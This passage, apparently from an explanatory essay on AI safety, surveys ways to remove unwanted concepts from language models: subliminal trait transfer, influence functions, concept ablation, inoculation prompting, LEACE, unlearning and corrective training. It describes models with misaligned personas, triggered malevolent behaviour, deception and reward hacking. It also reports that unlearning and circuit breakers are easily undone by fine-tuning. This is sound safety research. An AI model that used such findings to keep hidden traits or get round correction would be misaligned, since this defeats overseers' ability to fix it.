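|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually small, and the strongest cases often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, transfer was more consistent, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of these experiments used small base models and preferences for animals, so we can't infer from them how easily a dangerous trait would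 spread between frontier models.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it faded when the low-rank adapter was too small or too large, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and largely vanished when the system prompts in training and testing differed. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, so adapters aren't essential, but the dependence on the prompt could limit how often the effect matters.

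A developer can guard against subliminal learning without knowing the trait by refusing to train on the outputs of models they don't trust, which requires knowing where the data came from. If subliminal learning required both models to have the same starting point, the developer could limit this rule to models closely related to the one they are training, but Tang's results make that less safe.

Statistics can sometimes detect the signal. Tang and colleagues generated random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first. These retained 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing a teacher's numbers with those of an unbiased model might therefore reveal that something is wrong, without identifying the problem.

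### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

If a trained model shows a dangerous ability, a developer could look for the documents responsible, delete them and train again. A commenter on the 2024 summary by Treutlein's team proposed using influence functions for this. They estimate how a behaviour would change if one document had been missing from the training data:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

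Here n is the number of training documents and f measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. ∇f and ∇Lᵢ are the slopes of f and of the loss on document i with respect to every weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the slopes of the average loss change with the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and uses it to predict each of three numbers, 1, 2 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets w to the mean, 3. To estimate how removing the 6 would change w, let f be w itself. The slope of the loss on that example is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the formula gives a change of −1. The actual change would be −1.5, since w would fall to the mean of 1 and 2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the missing example was a third of the data. For one example among a thousand, the error would be about 0.1%.

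The calculation takes a lot of computation. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the slopes for every document they want to check. To confirm the result, they have to train the model again without the suspected documents, possibly several times.

Influence functions don't require a name for the concept, but they do require an example of the behaviour to define f. They are also less helpful when the evidence is spread out. If a model inferred a city from thousands of distances, each document has a tiny influence, and deleting the hundred most influential ones would leave plenty of evidence. Still, a document's influence is closer to what a developer cares about than its subject matter is. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text by its measured influence on a dangerous ability, which could catch documents that contribute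 to the ability without mentioning it.

### Controlling what training can use

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change what the network learns from it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, blocks a chosen direction while the model trains. If v is a vector of length 1 and x is a layer's activity, the method replaces x with

x − (x · v)v

During fine-tuning, the developer can block a concept by setting the component of the model's activations along the concept's direction, v, to zero. If v represents a villainous persona, gradient descent can't lower the loss by making that persona more active where the direction is blocked, so it has to find another way to fit the examples. The developer stops blocking the direction after fine-tuning. The method needs no labelled examples, because a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool can supply candidate directions. But someone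 has to recognise the harmful ones, and an unfamiliar concept might look like noise.

Inoculation prompting takes almost the opposite approach. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, such as "write insecure code", to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the model can give the bad answers by following the instruction, training is less likely to make it behave badly in general. The developer must be able to describe the trait in words. A trained "word" like those Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma could perhaps replace the description, though training one requires examples of the trait. Zhao's experiments with behaviours learned under unusual instructions also suggest that the model may still show the trait when given the instruction.

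Another method, presented in 2026, reserves a place for a concept before training starts. Its developers trained a small network to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them. A term in the loss pulled about 83 examples labelled "red", out of roughly 96,000 examples, towards one fixed direction. At first, deleting the weights for that direction also damaged cyan, because the network had used the same direction for other colours. When they added a term that kept everything off the direction early in training, the deletion removed red without measurable damage to cyan.

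Nobody has to search for the concept afterwards, which avoids many of the problems with sparse autoencoders. But the developers have not yet shown that the method works in a transformer, and they had to choose the concept in advance. They suggest reserving more dimensions than a concept is likely to need, which could be done without knowing its exact shape. They would still need labelled examples.

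Gradient routing has a similar aim but controls which weights each piece of labelled data can change. Rathi and Radford note that it could in principle cope with imperfect labels, because the network's representations may draw related but unlabelled material into the same region. This would help remove an implicit concept if people had already labelled something close to it.

### Erasing a direction, and what happens above it

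After training, a developer can edit the network's activity directly. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a 2023 method, shifts the activity so that examples with the concept and examples without it have the same average. This mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can predict the concept's label from the edited activity better than by giving the same answer every time. LEACE also keeps the average squared change to the activity as small as possible. Calculating the two averages requires examples labeled for the concept.

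The office emails from earlier show what the guarantee covers. Hurry and seniority are each active in a fifth of the emails, independently of each other, and Q is active when both are. If we apply LEACE to hurry in the later layer, where the network has already computed Q, the three numbers change as follows:

| Email | Before (hurry, seniority, Q) | After erasing hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0.04) |
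| Hurry only | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, −0.16) |
| Seniority only | (0, 1, 0) | (0.2, 1, 0.04) |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | (0.2, 1, 0.84) |

The third number now averages 0.04 for hurried and unhurried emails alike, so a linear probe can't detect hurry. But a nonlinear layer could recover it perfectly, since the third number is exactly 0.04 only when the writer isn't in a hurry. Q also survives, because 0.84 is far above the other values. Erasing a lower concept after the network has computed a higher one can leave the higher one intact.

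Applying LEACE to the earlier layer, which represents only hurry and seniority, gives a different result. LEACE sets hurry to 0.2 for every email. The network then computes Q as max(0, 0.2 + seniority − 1), which is 0.2 for every senior writer and 0 for everyone else. Q no longer depends on hurry, so a developer who could name hurry but not Q would have disabled Q. But in a real network, a later layer might detect hurry from the words again and restore Q.

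Removing the lower concept before training is more reliable, at least in small networks. Abbe's network couldn't learn the product of ten inputs without the simpler terms, and Zhao's transformers couldn't learn a sum's lower digits without the thousands digit. Preventing a tall stack may therefore be easier than taking one apart, provided someone knows which lower concept matters and the network doesn't need that concept for anything else.

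### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods change a model's weights instead of editing its activity. A common one, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces activity close to a random vector, while activity on other text stays the same. The developer must supply examples of both kinds of text.

Such a model does badly on questions about the subject, but the knowledge might still be in the weights. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test for this. They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and retrained the model on only some. If accuracy on the other facts also recovers, the model must have kept them, because the retraining can't have taught them. In their tests, most of that accuracy did recover.

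Newer results also suggest that unlearning is shallow. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, RMU initially reduced medical performance more than their own method did. But the RMU model caught up with one trained on unfiltered data after 150,000 tokens, about a fourteenth of what their method required. The initial drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of how much a method has removed. Rathi and Radford likewise found that a model treated with RMU needed a thirteenth as many tokens to recover as one trained on text with the medical tokens removed.

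Retraining can undo the removal of a concept even when the text is about something else. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no focus on biology, quickly undid its effect.

A model could relearn a stacked concept particularly fast. If a developer removes Q but leaves hurry and seniority, the concepts it is built from, gradient descent can rebuild Q by restoring only a few weights, and would tend to do so whenever Q helps with prediction. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove hurry or seniority as well, and the model would lose whatever else it uses that concept for.

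### Training against the behaviour

A good objection to this concern about names is that ordinary corrective training doesn't identify any concept. The developer shows the model better answers, and gradient descent changes whatever produced the bad ones. OpenAI's misaligned model recovered after training on 120 examples of secure code, and the training would have worked just as well if nobody had found the "toxic persona" feature.

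*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides broader evidence. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, hallucination and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any of them failed to improve.

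For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems where human researchers submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results. No one had to find out which internal concepts caused the failures.

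But people had specified all ten failures in advance and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because success was measurable, and contrast them with harder-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. A benchmark can substitute for naming the concept, but someone still has to know what harm to test for. The range of tests also matters, because training against a single benchmark did not produce an improvement that generalised.

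Corrective training also has the weakness that Ruthenis identified, because it can't correct the weights that read Q if none of the examples activates Q. This would rarely happen by accident in the email model, where one email in 25 activates Q, but a concept with a rare trigger is much easier to miss. For example, the Terminator model might keep its malevolent behaviour through a lot of training on prompts set in other years, unless the training happened to affect that behaviour by changing weights that the two characters share.

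Even when the concept is active, training may correct only its effect. Suppose a developer trains the email model to greet everyone, even in emails from hurried superiors. The easiest change may be to weaken the link from Q to the missing greeting. The network would still compute Q, and any other behaviour that depends on Q would continue until someone noticed it too.
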